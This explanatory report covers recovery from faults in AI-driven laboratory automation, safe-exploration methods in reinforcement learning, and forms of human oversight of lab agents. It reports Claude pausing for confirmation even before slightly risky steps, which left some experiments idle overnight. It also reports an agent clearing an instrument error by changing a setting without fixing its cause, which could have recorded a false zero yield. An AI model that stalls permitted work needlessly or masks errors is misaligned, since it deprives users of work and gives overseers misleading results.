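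The best-documented physical recovery comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control atoms. A feedback system keeps each laser locked to an exact frequency. When a strong disturbance breaks the lock, the computer stops. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock. At night, the expert may have to drive to the laboratory first.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains why turning a laser's control back may not restore its original frequency. Filters inside the laser make it favour certain frequencies, called modes. QuEra compares the laser to a ball on a see-saw with several dips. If the board tilts far enough, the ball rolls into another dip and stays there when the board is levelled. In the same way, the laser can settle into another mode, where it is stable and looks locked but has the wrong frequency. Like the gels that respond differently after heating,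 the laser shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its past settings as well as its current ones.

QuEra's recovery program handles a broken lock in four steps:

1. It reads the instruments and classifies the disturbance. Nobody tells it what happened.
2. If the laser is still close to the right frequency, it adjusts only one or two controls.
3. If the laser has jumped to another mode, it moves the coarse control past the point at which the laser jumps back, then eases off to catch the right mode.
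4. It reports success only if one signal confirms that the laser is locked and a separate measurement shows the correct absolute wavelength.

The separate measurement in the last step is essential because a laser locked to the wrong mode would pass the first test.

The company tested the program 100 times on each of seven kinds of disturbance, and the program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for faults that left the wavelength unchanged and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults. The same condition of the test equipment caused all five failures. Each time, the program correctly reported that it had failed, and the laser was back on target before the next trial.

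People also walked through the laboratory during the weeks of the pilot, and the laser jumped modes 43 times without deliberate disturbance. The system recovered it every time. These cases are more realistic than the 700 trials, but with only 43 of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

### Who did the recovering?

Claude wrote the program, a fixed script that makes every decision in operation without Claude's involvement. A QuEra press release (2026) describes it as a conventional program that people can inspect. The 99.3% figure therefore measures the script's performance, not an agent's judgement during a live fault.

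The agent experimented beforehand on a testbed with about $700,000 worth of equipment. It proposed a recovery, tried it on the laser and used the result to refine the program. According to noze, separate copies of Claude proposed changes, wrote them into the script, ran it and read the logs. A team of four had earlier spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script by hand, but that script handled only the failures the team had anticipated, and noze puts its success rate at 58%.

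The agent could run hundreds of experiments because a failed attempt usually left the laser intact. An agent could not have learned to rescue a unique tissue sample this way. The laser agent still needed help from an engineer, who more than once caught it before it spent effort on something that only looked right. According to noze, it also could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment.

Claude also often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night. QuEra's team indicated in noze that it preferred this to an agent with too little caution. That preference makes sense for a laser, because a pause only delays the work, but cells left outside their incubator can deteriorate while the agent waits.

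The team then used the agent to make the lock more stable, which reduces the need for recovery. The agent evaluated about 12,500 combinations of settings, and the system reversed every change that broke the lock. Before this work, the unattended lock failed 1.6 times an hour. With the new settings, it did not fail during a 19-hour test.

All of this took place on a testbed, and QuEra plans to move the recovery program to live machines next. If the laser's lock breaks in the middle of a long calculation, the result may be beyond repair even after the laser recovers, and someone then has to start the calculation again.

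### When software should refuse to restart

A laser gives a clear signal when it has lost its lock, whereas an experiment can stop without any error message. *La Agente Óptima* deals with this in RoBridge, the software through which its agent controls a chemistry robot. Every time anyone asks for the robot's status, RoBridge checks whether the experiment is still running, and it then applies these rules:

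| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| RoBridge can't tell whether the experiment is running | It reports "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone |
| A device dropped out or a sensor took too long to respond | It restarts the series of experiments automatically |
| The cause is a configuration error, an impossible recipe or a programming fault | It doesn't restart, because the same fault would return |
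| The same fault has happened twice in a row | It requires a person, whatever kind of fault it is |
| RoBridge itself crashed during an experiment | It puts the robot into an error state and doesn't resume the experiment |

The first rule prevents a failed status check from destroying a healthy experiment. An unnecessary restart could waste material, while waiting usually only delays the diagnosis. But if a reaction were overheating, waiting would be the greater risk, so a laboratory would still need an independent cut-out.

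RoBridge recognises a repeated fault by comparing the type of error and the device or setting involved. It ignores the text of the error message because the times and volumes in it change each time. It keeps its count of repeated faults on disk, so restarting the software doesn't erase it. Only a successful run or a person who takes responsibility for the robot resets the count. The design has two independent budgets for automatic restarts, but its description of failures explains only the one that uses this count.

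A limit of two is strict, but a simple calculation supports it. Assume that 90% of faults are temporary and that a restart clears 95% of those, but none of the lasting ones. If the same fault returns after one restart, the chance that it is a lasting fault has risen from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 69\%$$

After a second failed restart it would be about 98%, so further attempts would mostly waste reagents.

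RoBridge treats a fault as temporary unless it is on the list of faults that forbid a restart, so an unfamiliar fault gets one automatic restart. That is acceptable for this robot because it uses only about 0.65 ml of liquid per experiment. For a large batch or a dangerous reaction, it would be safer to list the faults that permit a restart and call a person for all others.

When RoBridge crashes, it marks every unfinished experiment as failed, and the agent must resubmit them. Only a technician can clear the error state, by logging in at the robot's own computer and confirming which vials are actually in the machine. If a vial is missing during a run, the robot can instead pause, wait for a technician to correct the layout and then continue.

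### Removing the error but not the cause

In the same project, the agent's first experiment on the chemistry robot failed because the instrument rejected a measuring time of 1.64 seconds. The agent changed the value to 1.6 seconds, a valid setting. Its monitoring program had already queued a second experiment with the invalid setting, so the agent had to stop that experiment.

Changing the value did not correct the underlying mistake, which was that the agent had not specified the measurement protocol. The instrument therefore probably used its default protocol for hydrogen, although the reaction product had to be identified by its fluorine. The operator noticed this and explained that 1.64 seconds was correct for the fluorine protocol. With the agent's original fix, the instrument might have run without reporting an error and found no product. The optimisation software could then have recorded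 a yield of zero for a reaction that had worked.

A later experiment gave a yield of 25.0% but failed the instrument's quality check. The program paused and left the result out of its data. The agent offered three choices: discard the result, accept it manually if an expert trusted it, or repeat the experiment. The operator chose to repeat it, and the same conditions gave 48.5% with a valid measurement. Repeating the experiment used more reagents, but accepting the first result could have steered the search away from conditions that were among the best so far.

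That kind of harm occurred in another experiment, in which the agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and soap whose droplets met a surface at a particular angle. Its program recorded every failure as 180°, the worst possible value. One failure came from a recipe with more ethanol than the robot could prepare, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later failures occurred because a lamp had moved slightly and the software couldn't find the droplet's outline. Those mixtures were good, with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results at that stage, but the program still recorded them as 180°.

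Recovery after a bad measurement includes correcting the data. The agent found the error in the record when it reviewed the results. It proposed starting a new search with the 18 valid measurements so nobody would have to repeat them. The new program retried a failed measurement up to twice and left the value blank if the retries also failed.

### Choosing the next step from the actual result

A robot that drops or misplaces something also has to work out what remains to be done. *Labference* (2026), a simulated benchmark, tests this ability. In one task, the robot must place two tubes of equal weight opposite each other in a centrifuge with 12 slots, numbered 0 to 11. If the first tube goes into slot 1, the second belongs in slot 7. If the first ends up in slot 2 by mistake, the robot can leave it there and put the second in slot 8. If the first never went in properly, the robot has to finish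 inserting it before loading the second.

The benchmark classes a completed run as clean if the robot made no errors, and as recovered if it made an error and corrected it. A run with an irreversible safety violation counts as neither, even if everything ends up in the right place. A robot therefore gets no credit for picking up a flask after spilling its contents.

The first results come from an easier task, in which a sample is already on a balance and the robot has to add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target. The researchers tested two general-purpose vision-language-action models, which they had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task, and a system controlled by a GPT language model.

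| System | Attempts | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% |

A robot that picked one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time, so the two vision-language-action models did no better than chance. In one run, $\pi_{0.5}$ needed to add 10 g but moved the 100 g weight onto the balance. Some runs suggested that the models kept choosing the same weight even when the target changed. A policy like this would probably recover poorly from a failure, because it can repeat a movement but doesn't adjust it to the reading on the balance.

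The GPT-driven system chose correctly every time but dropped some weights. After a correct choice, it and $\pi_{0.5}$ each completed eight of 10 attempts, so better reasoning didn't make the grip more reliable. The system tried to pick up the weights it dropped, but *Labference* doesn't yet report how often it succeeded. A dropped metal weight is easier to recover than a dropped glass vial, which may break.

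Speed is another obstacle. The GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computation per attempt for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulator can be paused while the model computes, but a real reaction continues. In the earlier heated-vessel example, the agent would have had only 20 seconds before the temperature passed its limit.

### Finding a misplaced rack

A real robot can recover from a similar error if the missing object is undamaged and a camera can find it. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, described a demonstration in which its robot arm went to fetch a rack of tubes that was not in its expected place. Most scheduling software would have stopped there and waited for a person.

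Automata's software instead called Claude, which used cameras on the bench to find the rack in a centrifuge. Claude proposed moving the rack to a scanner and repeating the failed scan. Automata's software checked this proposal, replanned the run and carried it out. Before continuing, it used a camera to confirm that the problem was gone.

This is a vendor's account of one example, and it doesn't include the number of attempts or a success rate. Automata also says that improperly placed labware causes roughly 80% of the errors associated with its robot arm. That suggests the method could be useful, but it couldn't fix all of these errors, since some misplaced containers will have tipped over or spilled.

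A camera can show where a rack is without showing what has happened to it. If someone left the rack in the centrifuge before the run, moving it is enough. If the centrifuge has already spun the tubes, their contents may have separated, and it could be wrong to spin them again or measure them immediately. The software would have to check the centrifuge's log before treating the tubes as unchanged.

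Some faults need a person to fix them even after a correct diagnosis. Automata's examples are a wrongly arranged liquid-handling deck and a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature.

### Why some recoveries work better than others

The cases differ too much for a fair comparison of success rates, but they differ in two ways that help to explain the results.

| Case | Materials after the fault | Check on the recovery | Outcome |
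|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra's laser | Intact | Absolute wavelength | 695 of 700 recovered |
| Automata's rack | Apparently intact | A second look by camera | Worked in a demonstration |
| Weighing in *Labference* | Intact, in simulation | Balance reading | 8 of 10 completed by the GPT-driven system, some after drops |
| Repeated yield measurement | Used up, but replaceable | The instrument's quality check | The repeat was valid |
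| Genentech's bubbles | Worse after each retry | The same disturbed sensors | Experts had to step in |

To recover by retrying, a system needs intact materials and an independent measurement to determine when to stop. If each attempt works 80% of the time, failures do no damage, and the measurement detects every failure, three attempts give a success rate of $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. The table shows how this rate changes with less reliable measurements or when a failed attempt ruins the material.

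| Conditions | Recovered | Failed, and the system knows | Failed, but looks successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, perfect check | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Three attempts, check misses 10% of failures | 97.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| No check, so the system never tries again | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| One attempt because failure ruins the material, perfect check | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last two rows have the same success rate, but their failures have very different consequences. A laboratory that detects a failure can discard the sample or call someone. If the failure looks like a success, the next step may rely on a spoiled sample or a false result.

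QuEra could have had this problem if its program had relied only on the laser-lock signal. As a comparable safeguard, a chemistry robot might use a balance to check the pump or a barcode scan to check the camera. When no such measurement exists and the sample is irreplaceable, the robot should keep what is left of it stable and wait for a person, even if a retry would probably work.

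## Can robots learn to avoid actions they cannot reverse?

Recovery works best when the materials are still intact, so researchers have tried to teach robots to avoid actions that ruin materials. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when it does well. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. At first it acts almost at random, because it can't find out which actions work without trying them.

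Learning by trial and error usually assumes that something can restore the starting state after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that a person often has to do this for a real robot, and learning stops while the robot waits. If a robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn to pour and someone takes a minute to refill the beaker each time, the refilling alone takes about 167 hours. If an attempt ruins an irreplaceable sample, nobody can restore the starting state.

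### The requirement to be able to return

Many learning algorithms also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that most physical systems don't have this property and would break before the robot had explored much. They instead require a minimum chance $\delta$ that the robot can get back to its home state $s_0$ whenever someone ends the experiment. If $s_T$ is the state at that moment, the requirement is

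$$\Pr(\text{the robot can return from } s_T \text{ to } s_0) \ge \delta$$

Suppose a vial can be in three states: in its rack (home), at the edge of the bench, or broken. The robot moves the vial to the edge to photograph it and then puts it back. Moving it to the edge always works, but on the way back the vial has a 10% chance of falling and breaking. No action leads out of the broken state.

If someone ends the experiment during the first photograph, the robot has a 90% chance of getting the vial back to the rack. Calculated at the start, the chance is $0.9^2$, or 81%, during the second photograph, because the vial may already have fallen, and 73% during the third. With $\delta = 0.8$, the robot may therefore plan two trips but not three. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that a list of safe states isn't enough, because safety also depends on how often the robot visits them.

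The limit has to cover the whole experiment. If the robot recalculates from scratch after each successful trip, the next trip always has a 90% chance of success, and the robot will continue until the vial breaks.

The robot must also know how to get back. Suppose two paths lead away from a ledge. One goes home and the other ends in a pit, and the robot has no way to tell which is which. A safe path exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

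Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to calculate. They tested it on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of Mars and could drive down steep slopes but not back up. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell in 15,000 steps.

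| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest limit more than doubled what it learned. The 70% limit gave the best result but allows a 30% chance of losing the rover, a risk that would be unacceptable for most laboratories with only one sample.

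A robot's route can be dangerous even if the robot is able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which used similar terrain, found that a rover needs both a way back and a separate rule against dangerous moves. With both, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

### Three methods from 2017 to 2021

The next methods are now mainly of historical interest, but newer systems reuse many of their parts.

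Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy tries to restore the starting state. The reset policy also learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates how well it could restore that state if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the chance that the reset will work. The robot carries out the forward policy's action only if

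$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise the reset policy takes over before the robot takes the action. A person has to step in only if the reset policy repeatedly fails.

In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, this method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. With a simulated runner on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, probably because the runner spent less time stuck after falling. But the method treats every manual reset as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they tested the method only in simulation.

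Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, consider a full reset impractical in many cases. Their recovery policy only has to bring the robot to a nearby safe state. A neural network called the safety critic estimates the risk of each proposed action:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $c$ is 1 at a step that breaks a safety condition and 0 otherwise. Breaking a safety condition ends the attempt. The factor $\gamma$ is usually below 1, so distant violations count less. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3. A spill certain to happen in five steps gives a risk of $0.9^5$, or 0.59, so the recovery policy takes over. If the spill is 12 steps away, the risk is 0.28 and the robot carries on with the task.

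Thananjeyan and colleagues measured successes per violation. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was three times as high, although each method had only three training runs there.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a person for help at that point, but this would work only if the person could act in time.

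*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events. The method trains a neural network to guess which of two shuffled observations from the same recording came first. Ferret (2021) illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. A glass that falls and shatters is always intact first and broken later, so the network can predict the order with near certainty. The ball bounces back up, so the network can do no better than 50%. The method treats a change as irreversible if the network's confidence in the order exceeds a threshold.

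A robot can use this estimate in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from the reward for each irreversible action, or it can reject such actions and choose again. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested both:

- In a simulated park, an agent that rejected irreversible actions learned to reach its goal without once stepping on the grass, which turns brown for good. The network had already learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random.
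- In a pole-balancing task, random actions with the same kind of filter kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. The better of two standard learning algorithms managed 2,801.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an agent with the penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, so a strict ban would have made those levels impossible.

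The order of events can be a misleading guide to whether an action is reversible. If a robot always opens a drawer and never closes it, the network may classify opening a drawer as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. Classifying an irreversible action as reversible is more dangerous in a laboratory. A protein sample that has been too warm for an hour may look the same afterwards, so a network given only camera images couldn't determine which picture came first and would classify the damage as reversible.

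*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing only observations that are close together in time, which means it can miss reversals that take a long time, and for applying one threshold to every situation. The proposed replacement updates its estimate of reversibility as the agent acts and adds an explicit rollback operation, which a simulator can provide but a chemistry bench can't.

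### A penalty for closing off options

A ban on irreversible actions would stop most laboratory work, because nearly every synthesis uses up its starting materials. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about cooking. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, although it can avoid breaking a vase when it crosses a room. The paper therefore uses a penalty that a valuable enough result can outweigh.

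The penalty depends on how many states the agent can no longer reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. If $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is the baseline, meaning the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, the relative reachability measure is

$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

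where $S$ is the set of all states. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $w \cdot d$, where $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose a laboratory contains one portion of reagent, which may be unused or used, and one vial, which may be intact or broken. This gives four possible states. Making a compound uses the reagent and earns a reward of 10. Knocking over the vial on the way saves time, which is worth 1 more. With a weight of 8, the results are:

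| Plan | Reward | States closed off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Make the compound and go around the vial | 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| Make the compound and knock over the vial | 11 | 3 of 4 | 5 |

The agent makes the compound without knocking over the vial. It would knock the vial over if the weight were below 4, and it would do nothing if the weight were above 20.

Older penalties depended only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state. Breaking one vial or a hundred made that state unreachable, so the penalty was the same. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vials, but not much larger if the vials are independent. The first broken vial makes half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the tenth only about 0.1%. The penalty is also the same whether a broken vial was empty or held the only sample. Krakovna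 and colleagues tested a related measure, attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could still achieve a range of other goals. This could give the sample more weight if many of those goals depended on it.

The choice of baseline can also cause bad behaviour. If the agent has to keep the starting state within reach, it may interfere with other people. In one example, it takes a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. A laboratory robot might similarly stop a colleague from using a reagent. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it.

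Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by asking only what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action, including any delayed effects. They tested this in small grid worlds, where a program can list every state, which is impossible for a chemistry bench.

### Learning in an imagined world

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to robot arms that work from camera images. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations, then improves through practice. A world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action, learns from examples of both success and failure. If it predicts a failure within the next few steps, a recovery policy takes over.

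They tested this on a real arm with three tasks, such as pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. On average, failures that required a person to step in fell by 73.1% during practice, leaving about a quarter of them, and performance improved by 11.3%. The 73.1% figure excludes any failures that people had to produce for the training examples.

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice itself into a world model, so a collision during practice breaks nothing. The method trains a vision-language-action model as follows:

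1. The robot's policy proposes 16 different attempts at a task, each in short blocks of eight movements.
2. A video model predicts what the camera would see during each attempt.
3. One neural network scores the predicted images for progress towards the goal. Another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step.
4. The policy becomes more likely to repeat attempts that scored better than the others. If the estimated collision risk of the group exceeds a limit, the training puts more weight on avoiding collisions.

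The researchers tested the method on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. The obstacle is near the target object at Level I, and farther away but in the robot's path at Level II. All the methods were trained only on Level I, so Level II tests whether they also avoid obstacles placed farther from the target. The last column averages the published results for the individual tasks.

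| Method | How it learns or stays safe | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Runs without a collision, Level I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | World model with a collision limit | 53.3% | 49.6% | 72.8% |
| SafeVLA | Reinforcement learning with a collision limit, without a world model | 45.0% | 49.5% | 71.3% |
| WMPO | World model, no safety limit | 44.9% | 46.1% | 64.4% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning for task success only | 39.9% | 43.3% | 61.4% |
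| OpenVLA-OFT | Collision-free demonstrations only | 39.0% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| WoVR | World model, no safety limit | 37.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| AEGIS | Control barrier functions that filter each movement | 28.5% | 30.5% | 81.5% |

This AEGIS had the fewest runs with collisions, but it completed only about a third of the tasks. It is not the AEGIS that monitors liquid-handling robots.

SafeDojo has a clear lead in safe success at Level I, mainly because it completed more tasks. It avoided collisions in only slightly more runs than SafeVLA, and about 17% of each method's successful runs included a collision. At Level II the two methods are practically equal. The percentages appear to come from 50 attempts at each task, which would make the difference a single attempt out of 800.

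The results on real robots are more favourable. In five tasks with a box in the way, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 35 of 50 attempts and SafeVLA in 18 of 50. With so few attempts, the true rates could plausibly be 56% to 81% for SafeDojo and 24% to 50% for SafeVLA, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

SafeDojo learns to avoid contact, which isn't the same as avoiding irreversible actions. Someone can put a box back after the robot bumps into it. The training labels record only whether contact happened, so the method can't distinguish a light touch from a blow that would break a flask. It also can't detect irreversible actions that involve no contact, such as pouring the wrong liquid.

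### Where do the examples of harm come from?

All of these methods seem to need examples of irreversible actions to learn from, and each real example does permanent damage. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. If 1% of a laboratory robot's actions were irreversible, the rate Ferret estimates for Sokoban, collecting 100 examples would take about 10,000 actions and might ruin 100 samples.

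A robot can avoid some irreversible actions without trying them if it recognises that they are similar to known dangers. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover measured the ground from a distance and could recognise a steep slope without driving down it. A robot that has seen one beaker break might also learn to be careful with other glassware. This works only if the danger is visible, and a robot can't tell by looking that a clear liquid will react with another one.

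Researchers can generate as many accidents as they want in simulation. SafeDojo used 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks, and no unsafe runs on real robots. SafeLab also learned its corrections in simulation, and they greatly raised the safe success rate.

However, most simulators don't model damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, address this by giving every object a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. For mechanical damage, the loss at each time step is

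$$\text{damage} = \Lambda \max(\text{load} - \text{threshold},\, 0)$$

where $\Lambda$ describes how quickly the object suffers once the load passes its threshold. If a beaker has a threshold of 20 newtons and loses 2 points for each newton above it, a load of 45 newtons costs it 50 points. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and spilled liquids, although only one of the two simulators they used supports these.

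Balaji and colleagues used this signal to train robots and to warn people who were recording demonstrations by remote control. The warnings made the demonstrations significantly safer. But people have to set the thresholds, so a robot can learn to avoid breaking a beaker only if someone has already entered how fragile the beaker is. None of the formulas covers chemical reactions, so a robot could ruin a synthesis in this simulator without losing any points.

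**Demonstrations** can show a robot where it is safe to be. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) starts with clumsy but safe demonstrations and records every state from which the task was completed. The robot may leave this set only if it has a plan to return to it. The set grows after each success. On a surgical robot learning to tie knots, this method succeeded in over 75% of the first 50 training rounds, while the alternatives succeeded in less than 5%.

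This requires no examples of harm, but it restricts the robot to what people have shown it and the area nearby. It also still relies on human judgement to specify which states are forbidden.

A robot learns more about the danger itself from demonstrations of failure. For *Recovery RL*, the researchers deliberately steered the robot towards obstacles under controlled conditions. In a simulated task of pulling out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but fewer gave much worse results. A laboratory could stage such failures with water and cheap glassware, though the results may not apply to a liquid that foams or reacts.

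**Human labels** don't require new accidents if recordings of past ones exist. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a network to judge whether the robot's current state is irreversible. To label a recording for such a network, a person only has to find the first irreversible state, because the robot then stays in irreversible states until someone helps. The person can check the middle step, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat, which takes about 10 judgements for a recording of 1,000 steps.

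The judgements may still be wrong, as were many of the draft labels for software tools, which Sufi made more severe. Physical actions can be harder to judge, because a video doesn't show that cells have died or that a solution is contaminated. A chemist can supply some of this knowledge without watching a recording, for example by marking every step that uses up a scarce reagent. But even a chemist may not know which steps are safe to try when nobody has made the compound before.

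## Which decisions should stay with a person?

If neither the robot nor its training data can show whether a step is safe, the laboratory can leave the decision to a person. But people sleep, overlook things and get tired of answering questions, so the laboratory has to choose which decisions are worth their attention.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can oversee an agent in four ways, and many laboratories combine them. A campaign here is a series of experiments with one goal.

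| Form of oversight | What the person does | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Reads every command and permits or rejects it | The agent waits |
| Approval of limits | Decides once what the agent may do during a campaign | The agent continues within the limits |
| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the work and interrupts it if necessary | The action continues |
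| Help on request | Answers when the agent or the software reports a problem | The machine waits, holds or continues, depending on its design |

The last column matters most at night. Machines that need a person's approval for each action stand idle if that person falls asleep, whereas machines that are only supervised keep working without the supervisor's oversight.

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy for laboratories, which correspond roughly to these forms:

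| Level | How the laboratory works | Closest form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person controls everything and the AI gives advice | The person makes every decision |
| 1, assisted | The AI carries out steps one at a time | Approval of each action |
| 2, human on the loop | The AI acts while a person watches continuously | Supervision with power to stop |
| 3, bounded autonomy | The AI works alone under defined conditions, with a person on standby | Approval of limits, plus help on request |
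| 4, supervised autonomy | The AI works alone for long periods and a person checks periodically | Approval of limits, plus occasional supervision |
| 5, full autonomy | The AI works independently, which is not currently achievable | None |

Under this scheme, a laboratory moves from level 2 to level 3 only after it has a record of incident-free operations, typically hundreds. An incident or a broken limit automatically sends it back to a lower level, and it can advance again once people have found and corrected the cause.

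Hundreds of operations are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even after the roughly 300 incident-free trials mentioned earlier, the true incident rate could still be almost 1%, or about one incident a day in a laboratory that performs 100 operations daily. A safety record also applies only to similar work, so 300 safe transfers of water wouldn't justify letting the agent handle acid unsupervised. It therefore makes more sense to set a level of autonomy for each kind of action than for the whole laboratory.

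Osprey, one of the software frameworks that *Safe-SDL* examines, requires a person to approve a complete plan before the agent can use any hardware. The plan lists the steps, their dependencies, and the resources they need. It also includes a safety assessment and the system's confidence in that assessment. The person can see how the steps of a 50-step protocol fit together and approve them all at once, instead of making 50 separate decisions.

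Approving a plan gives the agent less freedom than approving limits, because the plan fixes the steps. Plan approval suits a synthesis with a known recipe better than a search, where each result affects the choice of the next experiment and the agent would need a new approval every time it changed the plan.

### Limits for a whole campaign

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested the approval of limits at the University of Toronto. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, operated an instrument that separates a liquid mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. The aim was to find which of six oxidant systems, and what amount of it, produced the most of a particular dye.

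The agent proposed the experiment and chemists reviewed it. People then filled 28 wells (small containers in a plate) by hand, 24 with different reaction mixtures and four with controls. From then on, the agent chose which well to measure next, interpreted the results and ranked the oxidants.

The agent drafted the limits for this work from the researcher's requirements. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume per injection, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher approved them once and had to switch on "agent execution", a separate permission that could be withdrawn at any time. The agent had no direct access to the instrument. Software on the laboratory server compared each request with the limits, and a second program on the instrument's computer checked the method, the queue and whether the instrument was free.

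The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software blocked or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

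Most of these refusals prevented waste or confusion rather than danger. Each came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when agent execution was off, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review. No refusal involved an unapproved method or too many injections, so the campaign didn't show how those two checks respond to a real violation.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest period without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This shows that the agent could work through a night's worth of measurements without asking anyone, although someone may still have been in the laboratory.

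The instrument produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells, and the agent flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. The agent found that the well with the most potassium permanganate produced the most dye. A separate analysis of the same data with the manufacturer's software also ranked that well first, and three chemists agreed that the measured signal was consistent with the dye.

### A changed limit and an untested stop

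About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval workflow. The campaign used 20 injections, within the original limit.

In this case the person who changed the limit had the authority to do so, and the change did no harm. But anyone who can edit such a record can change what the agent may do without recording a proper approval. A laboratory could prevent this by making each approval work like the ion laboratory's authorisation tokens, so that it covers one exact set of limits and lapses when any of them changes.

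The limit also excluded 11 single injections that the agent had made before the researcher approved the campaign. This omission was harmless here, because each injection normally used 0.2 microlitres from a well that held more than a millilitre. If the sample were scarce, the limit would have to cover every use of it, including tests before the campaign.

Liu and colleagues used neither the emergency stop nor the ordinary stop button during the campaign. The emergency stop is designed to block new requests and prevent new results from waking the agent, but not to interrupt an injection already running. This is acceptable for a measurement that takes about seven minutes and uses almost no material, but a pump adding acid to a beaker would need a stop that acts on the pump.

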